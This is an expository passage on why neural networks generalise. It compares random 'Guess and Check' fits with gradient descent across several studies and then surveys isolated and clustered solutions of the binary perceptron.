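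Pakman and colleagues object that volume is not a basic explanation of generalisation, since whether a set of weights generalises depends on the task. They prefer to explain it by "simplicity bias", the tendency of simple functions to take up much more weight space than complicated ones. This bias helps only when the true function is simple. In Bland's network, it favours constant answers over XOR.

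### Tests on a handful of images

Chiang and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis on LeNet, which has more than 10,000 weights. They used 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and drew weights uniformly between −1 and 1. Guess and Check was about as accurate on new images as stochastic gradient descent and much better than linear models, and it improved as the network became wider. For larger training sets, they replaced Guess and Check with other gradient-free searches, such as changing one weight at a time. These searches also matched gradient descent, but according to the slides, they don't test the volume hypothesis directly.

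The match between Guess and Check and SGD depended on how Chiang and colleagues compared the networks. Scaling up the weights of a correct ReLU classifier lowers its loss without changing any answer, so they rescaled every network, sorted them into bands by rescaled loss, and compared only networks in the same band. They concede in their slides that without the bands "SGD would perform much much better", because most networks that Guess and Check finds have a higher loss.

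Peleg and Hein found two problems with this evidence. The first was the starting weights for gradient descent. Weights between −1 and 1 give such large outputs that the loss is tiny as soon as every training image is correct. The gradient then almost vanishes, and training practically stops. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and 2,000 networks per method, the average accuracy on new images was:

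| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check | 82.8% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, weights from −1 to 1 | 83.6% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Rescaling the starting distribution makes no difference to Guess and Check, because the scale of a layer doesn't affect a ReLU network's predicted classes. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved nearly all of them on new images.

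The second problem was the rescaling of the loss. Chiang and colleagues divided a network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). That product overstates how strongly a wide layer can amplify its input. A 100 by 100 identity matrix amplifies nothing, but its Frobenius norm is 10. Peleg and Hein divided instead by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input, measured at the training and test images. Within a fixed band of this loss, Guess and Check became worse as the network widened, the opposite of the earlier result.

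They therefore based their conclusions on plain average accuracy, for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small network with skip connections. Widening the network improved the accuracy of gradient descent but barely changed that of Guess and Check. It also didn't change the probability that a random draw fits the data. Adding layers lowered this probability and the accuracy of Guess and Check, and gradient descent got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent and the harm of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth always hurts, since deep networks do well when data are plentiful.

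The experiments contradict the claim that gradient descent merely finds typical fits, at least with up to 32 training images. They don't show whether the claim also fails with thousands of images. Guess and Check can't be used on many more images, because even at its accuracy of 82.8%, each extra image raises the number of random draws needed by about 21%, and real data sets have tens of thousands of images.

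### Sampling functions instead of weights

If the network is very wide, one can avoid drawing many sets of weights that don't fit the data. The outputs of an infinitely wide random network at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, as in the random fields that Bray and Dean studied. One can therefore calculate the distribution of outputs for new inputs among networks that fit the training data, and sample from it directly.

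Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, used this approximation for a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and 10,000 training images, where the task was to separate even digits from odd ones. They defined a function by its answers on 100 test images, which gives $2^{100}\approx10^{30}$ possible functions that fit the training set. They trained a million networks with stochastic gradient descent, drew a million functions from the posterior, and counted how often each function appeared in the two samples.

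The average error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the posterior. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample, and their frequencies in the two samples typically agreed within a factor of ten. Functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement on clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and with several variants of gradient descent. They conclude that gradient descent behaves, to a first approximation, like a draw from the posterior, and that the bias towards good solutions is already present in the untrained network.

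The number $10^{30}$ makes the agreement look more remarkable than it is. Both methods make fewer than two mistakes in 100 images, and only about 167,000 functions make three or fewer. If a few test images are ambiguous, both methods will often fail on the same ones. The Gaussian calculation is also an approximation, and Peleg and Hein note that it relies on infinite width. The result is still evidence for the volume hypothesis, because random fits were as good as trained ones on a training set more than 300 times larger than Peleg and Hein's.

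### Width and depth in a solvable case

Alexander and colleagues proved that Guess and Check can be worse than gradient descent. Their problem is to recover a hidden matrix $W^*$ from fewer measurements than it has entries. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. The matrix has low rank, meaning that a few rows generate all the others. The network learns a matrix

$$W=W_d\,\sigma(W_{d-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1)),$$

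where $d$ is the depth and the size of the inner matrices is the width. Generalisation means predicting the measurements that nobody made.

The first theorem covers activation functions with $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$, such as tanh or the identity. As the width grows, the chance that a network found by Guess and Check generalises approaches the chance for a network drawn at random without checking its fit to the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks like one over the square root of the width.

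The linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ from the first section shows why. Every perfect fit has $w_1+w_2=1$, and the true rule also has $w_1-w_2=1$. If the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variances, their sum and difference are independent too, so keeping only draws with the right sum doesn't make the right difference any more likely. In a very wide factorisation, the entries of $W$ also become independent Gaussians, so the measurements carry no information about the rest of the matrix.

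Gradient descent succeeds on the same problem. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had already proved that, with suitable measurements and a two-layer network without activation functions, gradient descent from very small random weights recovers the hidden matrix with high probability.

Depth has the opposite effect in the second theorem, which assumes no activation functions, a hidden matrix of rank one, suitable measurements, and Gaussian weights rescaled so that the product of the layers has length 1. The chance that Guess and Check fails to generalise is then at most of order $1/d$. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction much more than the others, so it is close to a matrix of rank one. If each layer halved the second direction relative to the first, ten layers would shrink it about a thousandfold. A 5 by 5 matrix has 25 entries, so fifteen measurements generally leave ten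 directions undetermined. A rank-one matrix of that size has only $5+5-1=9$ degrees of freedom, so fifteen measurements are more than enough.

In experiments of exactly this size, Guess and Check improved with depth but got worse with width, until it was no better than chance. Gradient descent did well at every width for the activations that the theory covers. Depth helps here because the hidden matrix has the structure that deep products tend to have. Depth didn't help in Peleg and Hein's image tasks, probably because random deep networks tend to compute functions that don't suit those images.

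The width theorem is consistent with the good generalisation that Mingard and colleagues found in the limit of infinite width, because the two results concern different inputs. Alexander and colleagues treat each column of $W$ as the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. These inputs are all perpendicular, and with the theorem's activation functions, an infinitely wide random network's outputs for perpendicular inputs are independent. Images of digits overlap heavily, so a network's output for one image constrains its outputs for similar ones.

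The theorem also fixes the loss threshold before letting the width grow. Alexander and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out good generalisation at every width if the threshold is small enough.

### Measuring the space around a trained network

Instead of waiting for a random draw to land on a good network, one can start from a trained network and measure how much space around it behaves the same way. Scherlis and Belrose call this the local volume. They measure behaviour by the KL divergence, which is zero when two networks predict the same probabilities and grows as the predictions differ. Their estimate for a network with $N$ weights works as follows:

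1. Choose a cutoff for the average divergence from the trained network, usually 0.01 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms).
2. Draw a random direction $u$ and find, by repeated halving, the distance $r(u)$ at which the divergence reaches the cutoff.
3. Repeat this for many directions, often 100, and average $r(u)^N$. The volume is
$$V=\frac{S_N}{N}\,\mathbb E\big[r(u)^N\big],$$
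where $S_N$ is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in $N$ dimensions. In two dimensions this is $\pi$ times the average squared radius.
4. Draw flat directions more often and correct the average for this preference.
5. Replace plain volume by probability under the Gaussian distribution of starting weights.

Step 4 is necessary because the average in step 3 depends on rare, very long directions that a sample almost never contains. Suppose an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions has half its axes of length 1 and half of length 10. Its radius in a random direction is about 1.41, but a ball with the same volume has a radius of 3.16. Volume scales with the 1,000th power of the radius, so a typical estimate is about 350 orders of magnitude too small. To find flat directions, Scherlis and Belrose use the running averages of squared gradients that the training method Adam already keeps. The volume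 estimate is never negative and is correct on average. By Markov's inequality, it therefore has at most a 10% chance of being ten or more times too large, so a larger estimate is almost always better.

Step 5 is necessary because some weights have no effect, such as those from a pixel that is always blank. The volume is infinite in those directions, while the Gaussian probability is finite.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability that a random draw from the starting distribution would behave like the trained model is about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. The volume of weights that behave like the network shrank during training, as the network's behavior became more specific.

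One experiment compared good and bad fits by training an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, once normally and once "poisoned" with a reward for errors on a separate set of images. The poisoned network fitted the training data but did worse on new images. It had the larger volume for much of the run, because the reward for errors slowed its learning. After about 30,000 steps, when its performance on training images and new images diverged, its volume fell below that of the ordinary network and stayed there.

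This agrees with the volume hypothesis but cannot establish it, because local volume measures the size of one region, while the hypothesis concerns the total volume of all bad fits. If a good region were a thousand times larger than a bad one, but there were a million times as many bad regions, most random fits would still be bad. Local volume describes where a network can move without changing its behaviour, so it also differs from the basin measure, which describes the starting points that lead to the network. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring those starting points next. They don't know how close their estimates of local volume are to the true values.

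### Counting fits by their accuracy

To measure total volumes, physicists use the density of states, which is the number of a system's configurations at each energy. Pakman and colleagues replaced the energy with two accuracies and estimated $g(A,Q)$, the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. Their weights could only be $+1$ or $-1$, so the number of settings is finite, though far too large to list. Guess and Check would almost certainly give the test accuracy $Q$ at which $g$ peaks among settings with perfect training accuracy.

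They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001:

1. Start from random weights with $g=1$ for every pair $(A,Q)$ and a factor $f=e$.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies $(A',Q')$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\big(1,\ g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$.
4. Multiply $g$ at the current pair by $f$ and count the visit.
5. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, reset the counts, replace $f$ by $\sqrt f$ and continue, until $f$ is almost 1.

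Each visit lowers the current pair's weight, so the walk moves on to rarer ones. With 20 coins, for example, only one arrangement in about a million is all heads, so a plain random walk would almost never reach it. A walk weighted by $1/g$ spends equal time at each of the 21 possible numbers of heads, and $g$ records the weighting needed to do this. Although the walk uses the test accuracy, it is only a way to measure networks, not to train them.

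Pakman and colleagues split the range of accuracies among several walkers that occasionally exchanged weights. They studied three small convolutional networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights on ten-class MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The longest run took 645 hours. For comparison, they trained the same binary networks with full-batch and stochastic versions of gradient descent. The accuracies on new images for the smallest network were:

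| Data | Training images | Random fit | Full-batch | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The advantage of gradient learning shrank between 30 and 300 images in all 12 comparisons (three networks, two data sets and two training methods). Between 300 and 600 images, it shrank in eight and grew slightly or moderately in four. At 600 images, trained networks were still 5 to 14 percentage points more accurate. The density of perfect fits became more sharply peaked with more data, so a random fit became more predictable.

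Pakman and colleagues use this trend to reconcile earlier results. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images and found a large advantage for gradient descent. Yang and colleagues, who estimated densities with methods from molecular simulation, used much larger data sets. In many of their cases the density of good fits peaked at an accuracy at least as high as that of carefully tuned gradient descent, though in one case this did not hold in wide networks. Mingard and colleagues' result with 10,000 images also fits the trend.

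The gap between random fits and full-batch gradient descent shrinks more clearly in percentage points than as a ratio of mistakes. For the smallest network on MNIST, random fits made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The results support a shrinking absolute gap, but don't yet show that it vanishes.

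Random fits here were consistently more accurate in wider networks, unlike in Peleg and Hein's tests, while extra depth sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. In an earlier Wang-Landau study of a small network on a spiral-shaped data set, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) found that typical perfect fits had high test accuracy and that this accuracy rose with depth.

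Typical fits may also have advantages that test accuracy doesn't measure. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned arithmetic with remainders, some sampled from the largest-volume region and others trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent. After memorising new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones dropped to about 75%.

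Pakman and colleagues caution that their networks are small and have binary weights, unlike the networks in common use. Binary weights may matter for the comparison with training, because in some binary models the typical weight settings that fit the data perfectly are isolated from one another.

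## The binary perceptron, where typical solutions are not the ones found

The binary perceptron is a single unit whose weights can only be +1 or −1, like the weights in Pakman and colleagues' networks. When the perceptron is large, almost every setting of its weights that fits random training data is isolated from all the others that fit. Some simple algorithms still fit the data, and two classes of algorithm have now been proved to do so by finding much rarer solutions.

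### Counting the solutions

The perceptron has $N$ weights $\sigma_i=\pm1$ and must satisfy $\alpha N$ random patterns, where $\alpha$ is the constraint density. Each pattern $x_\mu$ is a list of $N$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the unit computes

$$h_\mu=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i x_{\mu i}.$$

The original model requires $h_\mu\ge\kappa$ for every pattern, where $\kappa$ is the margin. With $\kappa=0$, this is the same as sorting random inputs into two random classes. The symmetric model, which is easier to analyse, requires $|h_\mu|\le\kappa$ instead. A solution is a setting of the weights that meets the requirement for every pattern.

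In the symmetric model with $\kappa=1$, a fixed setting satisfies one pattern with probability 0.683, the chance that a standard Gaussian number lies between −1 and 1. The patterns are independent, so the expected number of solutions is

$$2^N\times0.683^{\alpha N}.$$

The expected number of solutions falls below 1 when $\alpha$ exceeds $\ln2/(-\ln0.683)\approx1.82$. With $N=100$ and $\alpha=0.5$, about $6.5\times10^{21}$ of the $1.3\times10^{30}$ weight settings are solutions, so Guess and Check would need about 200 million draws. With $N=1{,}000$ and the same $\alpha$, it would need about $10^{83}$ draws.

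In the symmetric model the typical count is close to this average. Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, proved that below the threshold the logarithm of the number of solutions stays within order $\log N$ of the logarithm of the average. In the original model with $\kappa=0$, however, each pattern halves the average count, which suggests a threshold of 1, but the true threshold is about 0.833. Between these two values the average is large, but a typical data set has no solutions.

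### What isolation means

A solution is isolated if no other solution lies within $\delta N$ sign changes of it, for some small fixed fraction $\delta$. Changing the signs of up to $\delta N$ weights then always makes the perceptron misclassify at least one pattern. Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, predicted that typical solutions of the original model are isolated at every positive density. They used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, to count the solutions at each distance from a typical solution. They found no others within a minimum distance proportional to $N$, and this distance grew with $\alpha$.

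Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, give a simple reason why typical solutions are isolated in large perceptrons. In a typical solution, about $\sqrt N$ of the patterns are only just satisfied, and changing one weight moves every $h_\mu$ by about $2/\sqrt N$, enough to break many of them. In the symmetric model with $\kappa=1$, one can calculate that a single change breaks about $0.57\,\alpha\sqrt N$ patterns on average. For $N=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.5$, this average is 28, and the chance of breaking none is about $5\times10^{-13}$. For $N=100$, it is only about 3, so around five of the 100 possible changes lead to another solution.

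Changing $k$ of the $N$ weights breaks about $0.57\,\alpha\sqrt{kN}$ patterns, while the number of ways to choose those weights grows roughly as $e^{k(1+\ln(N/k))}$. When $k/N$ is small, the first effect is stronger, so no other solution is likely to exist that close. The two effects balance when $k$ is about 0.14% of the weights for $\alpha=0.5$ and 1.1% for $\alpha=1$.

This calculation fixes a solution and then draws patterns that the solution satisfies, which favours data sets with many solutions. Perkins and Xu used their result on the number of solutions to correct for this, and proved that almost all solutions of the symmetric model are isolated at every density below the threshold, assuming that a certain function has the simple shape seen in its plots. Abbe, Li and Sly proved the same by showing that the number of solutions, divided by its average, converges to a fixed distribution.

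Neither method works for the original model, where the typical count is exponentially smaller than the average. Gong and Li avoided the comparison by letting the number of patterns vary at random, which makes the effects of different patterns easier to separate. They proved that, with probability at least $1-e^{-c\sqrt N}$ for some constant $c>0$, all but a fraction $e^{-c\sqrt N}$ of the solutions are isolated. This holds for both models at every density and margin.

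### Rare clusters that algorithms can reach

Because the solutions are isolated, finding one seemed likely to be hard. *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2019) compares the surface to a golf course, where nothing near a hole shows which way to go. In related problems, such as colouring a random graph, known efficient algorithms fail at about the density where the solutions break into distant clusters. Since the perceptron's solutions are isolated at every density, Huang and Kabashima concluded that the search time must grow exponentially with $N$.

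Yet several simple algorithms fit random patterns at densities of 0.69 to 0.75, in time almost proportional to the size of the data. In *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) started from a solution found by one of these algorithms and changed one weight at a time. They could move a distance proportional to $N$ without leaving the set of solutions. The algorithms were finding solutions in large clusters, which a uniform draw almost never hits.

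To study such clusters they changed the sampling rule. Let $\mathcal N(\sigma,d)$ be the number of solutions at distance $dN$ from a solution $\sigma$. The re-weighted measure gives each solution the probability

$$P(\sigma)\propto\mathcal N(\sigma,d)^{\,y}.$$

With $y=0$ this is the uniform draw, and a larger $y$ favours solutions with many others nearby. Suppose there are $10^{12}$ isolated solutions with a weight of 1 each, and a cluster of $10^6$ solutions, each with $10^4$ others nearby. A uniform draw lands in the cluster about one time in a million. With $y=1$ the chance is about 1%, and with $y=2$ it is about 99%.

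Baldassi and colleagues calculated the local entropy, $\frac1N\log\mathcal N(\sigma,d)$, under this measure. At every density below 0.833, the best solutions had exponentially many other solutions around them. Very close to such a solution, the count was almost as high as if there were no patterns, so nearly every nearby setting was also a solution. Above a density of about 0.77, the calculation became inconsistent. They took this as a sign that the large connected structure around these dense cores breaks up.

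*Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues, 2016) turned the measure into a search method. Several copies of the perceptron search at once, and a penalty on the distance between them pulls them together. The copies can stay close and all fit the data only in regions where solutions are dense. With three copies at $\alpha=0.3$, the number of steps grew as about $N^{1.7}$, but without the attraction it grew exponentially. For $N=6{,}401$, the fitted curves give roughly 400,000 steps with attraction and 3 billion without.

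These calculations again rely on the replica method, but Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that such clusters exist when $\alpha$ is small enough. They count two solutions as neighbours if they differ in one weight. In the symmetric model there is then a connected cluster that contains solutions differing in all $N$ weights, and in the original model one that spans almost as far. They also proved that an algorithm with a running time of order $N^2$ finds a solution in such a cluster:

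1. Give most of the weights arbitrary signs.
2. Let the patterns vote on each weight in a smaller block, and give it the sign that the majority prefers.
3. Repeat with smaller and smaller blocks, counting only the votes of the patterns that are furthest from safety.

The proof relies on the signs in step 1 being arbitrary. Changing one of them and rerunning the later steps gives another solution, and Abbe and colleagues show how to fill in the path between the two.

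They also prove that almost all solutions that satisfy every pattern with some slack lie in clusters whose width is proportional to $N$. Such solutions are rare. In the symmetric model with $\alpha=0.5$ and $N=1{,}000$, only about one solution in $6\times10^{16}$ would remain valid if the margin shrank from 1 to 0.9.

### Algorithms that avoid isolated solutions

Even though clusters exist, algorithms might still find isolated solutions. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* that a stable algorithm, one whose output changes little when the patterns change slightly, finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.84. If the algorithm almost always finds some solution, the chance that this solution is isolated is close to zero.

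Li and Schoenbach proved a stronger result for online algorithms, which read the data one weight at a time and must fix each sign before seeing the data for the next weight. Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, show that the chance of ending at an isolated solution vanishes as $N$ grows, at every density:

1. Suppose that only a few weights remain, fewer than the isolation distance. At most one choice of their signs can complete an isolated solution, because two such solutions would be too close together.
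2. The data for the remaining weights are interchangeable. An algorithm that succeeds must therefore give each weight the sign that it would have had if it had come next, so a single fixed rule determines all the remaining signs.
3. Since no other choice works, changing any one of these signs breaks a pattern. At least one pattern must therefore be very close to its limit.
4. Under a fixed rule the sums $h_\mu$ are nearly Gaussian, and they rarely satisfy every pattern while coming that close to a limit.

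Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, give an online algorithm that finds a solution with high probability in the original model at densities below 0.327. Sampling uniformly from the solutions therefore yields an isolated one with probability close to 1, while this algorithm yields one with probability close to 0.

### The overlap gap

Dense clusters do not make the problem easy at every constraint density. The overlap of two solutions $\sigma$ and $\tau$ is the average of $\sigma_i\tau_i$ over the weights, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they differ in half the weights. A problem has the overlap-gap property if the overlap of two solutions can be high or low but not in between, even when the solutions fit slightly different data sets.

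Such a gap prevents stable algorithms from finding solutions. Running the algorithm twice on the same data gives two outputs with an overlap of 1. We then replace the second data set with fresh patterns a little at a time, until the two sets are unrelated and their solutions are far apart. Because the algorithm is stable, its output changes in small steps, so at some point the overlap must fall inside the gap. No pair of solutions has such an overlap, so the algorithm must have failed on at least one data set. Full proofs use groups of $m$ solutions instead of pairs, because gaps for groups appear at lower densities.

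Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model*, applied this argument to small margins $\kappa$. Solutions exist up to a density of about $1/\log_2(1/\kappa)$, but the best known algorithm works only up to order $\kappa^2$. They proved that the overlap gap is present, and stable algorithms fail, from order $\kappa^2\log_2(1/\kappa)$ upward. For $\kappa=0.01$ and ignoring constant factors, solutions exist up to about 0.14, the algorithm works up to 0.0001, and the overlap gap begins at 0.0007. Wide clusters exist at every density below the threshold for solutions to exist, so the presence of these clusters alone cannot explain where algorithms succeed.

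Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026) use the replica method in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* to estimate that the gap in the original model, with $\kappa=0$, appears at a density of 0.784 or lower. Kim and Roche gave the first algorithm with a proven guarantee in 1998, and Li, Schramm and Zhou later improved on it.

| Density $\alpha$ | Original model, margin 0 |
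|---|---|
| 0.005 | Kim and Roche's algorithm provably works below this |
| 0.1 | Li, Schramm and Zhou's algorithm provably works up to this |
| 0.327 | Jo and Lee's algorithm provably works below this |
| 0.69 to 0.75 | the best simple algorithms reach this in experiments |
| 0.784 | estimated upper limit for the start of the overlap gap |
| 0.833 | no solutions above this |

The overlap gap rules out only particular classes of algorithm. Li and Schoenbach point out that a problem can have the gap without being hard.

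### Fits that generalise

With random classes there is nothing to generalise, so researchers also study a version in which a second binary perceptron, the teacher, chooses the class of each pattern. They then test how often a solution agrees with the teacher on new inputs. Baldassi and colleagues found in 2015 that typical solutions are isolated in this version too, and that the solutions found by simple algorithms agree with the teacher more often than typical ones do. This contradicts the volume hypothesis's claim that training does about as well as a typical random fit.

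Malatesta and colleagues extend the comparison to imperfect fits. They estimate that the wide region of perfect fits disappears above a density of about 1.15. From there up to about 1.25, the only perfect fits apart from the teacher are isolated. Between 1.25 and 1.49 the teacher is the only perfect fit, but efficient algorithms cannot find it. A wide region of settings with a few training errors survives throughout, and a message-passing algorithm that tolerates errors reaches it. These settings generalise better than typical ones sampled at the same tolerance for errors. A setting with a higher training error can therefore be easier to find and better on new data than a typical isolated one.

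### Continuous weights and more layers

The isolation depends on the weights being binary. If two lists of continuous weights both give a positive sum for every pattern, then so does every mixture of the two, so the straight line between them consists entirely of solutions. This argument fails for binary weights because a mixture of two binary lists is generally not binary. A single unit with continuous weights and zero margin therefore has no isolated solutions, and it can store about $2N$ random patterns instead of $0.833N$. In deeper over-parameterised networks with continuous weights, the set of perfect fits is not convex, but it is still typically a connected surface.

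Isolation also depends on how the sampling rule treats errors. Malatesta and colleagues considered sampling that allows mistakes but penalises them. If every mistake carries the same penalty, typical settings remain isolated however small that penalty is. If the penalty rises smoothly from zero with the size of the mistake, as in many ordinary training losses, this isolation disappears at any finite penalty. Even among perfect fits, it disappears if sampling sufficiently favours solutions that satisfy the patterns with room to spare.

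The difference between typical and reachable solutions may carry over. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, study single-layer models with binary and with continuous weights. They calculate the exact performance limit for algorithms whose output changes at most in proportion to changes in the data, a class that includes many gradient-based methods. The calculation does not require knowing the best possible result, which is still an open problem for many of these models. The theory does not cover networks with hidden layers.

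For networks with several layers, the evidence is experimental. In 2015, Baldassi and colleagues trained a multilayer network with about ten million binary weights on handwritten digits. It fitted the whole training set and misclassified 1.25% of new images. Its solution lay in a large connected cluster of solutions, and a random walk through the cluster led to ones that did worse on new images. In 2016 they found that their results depended only weakly on the number of values a weight could take, and conjectured that similar reasoning applies to conventional networks. No one has shown that typical perfect fits of such networks differ from trained ones as sharply as they do in the binary perceptron.
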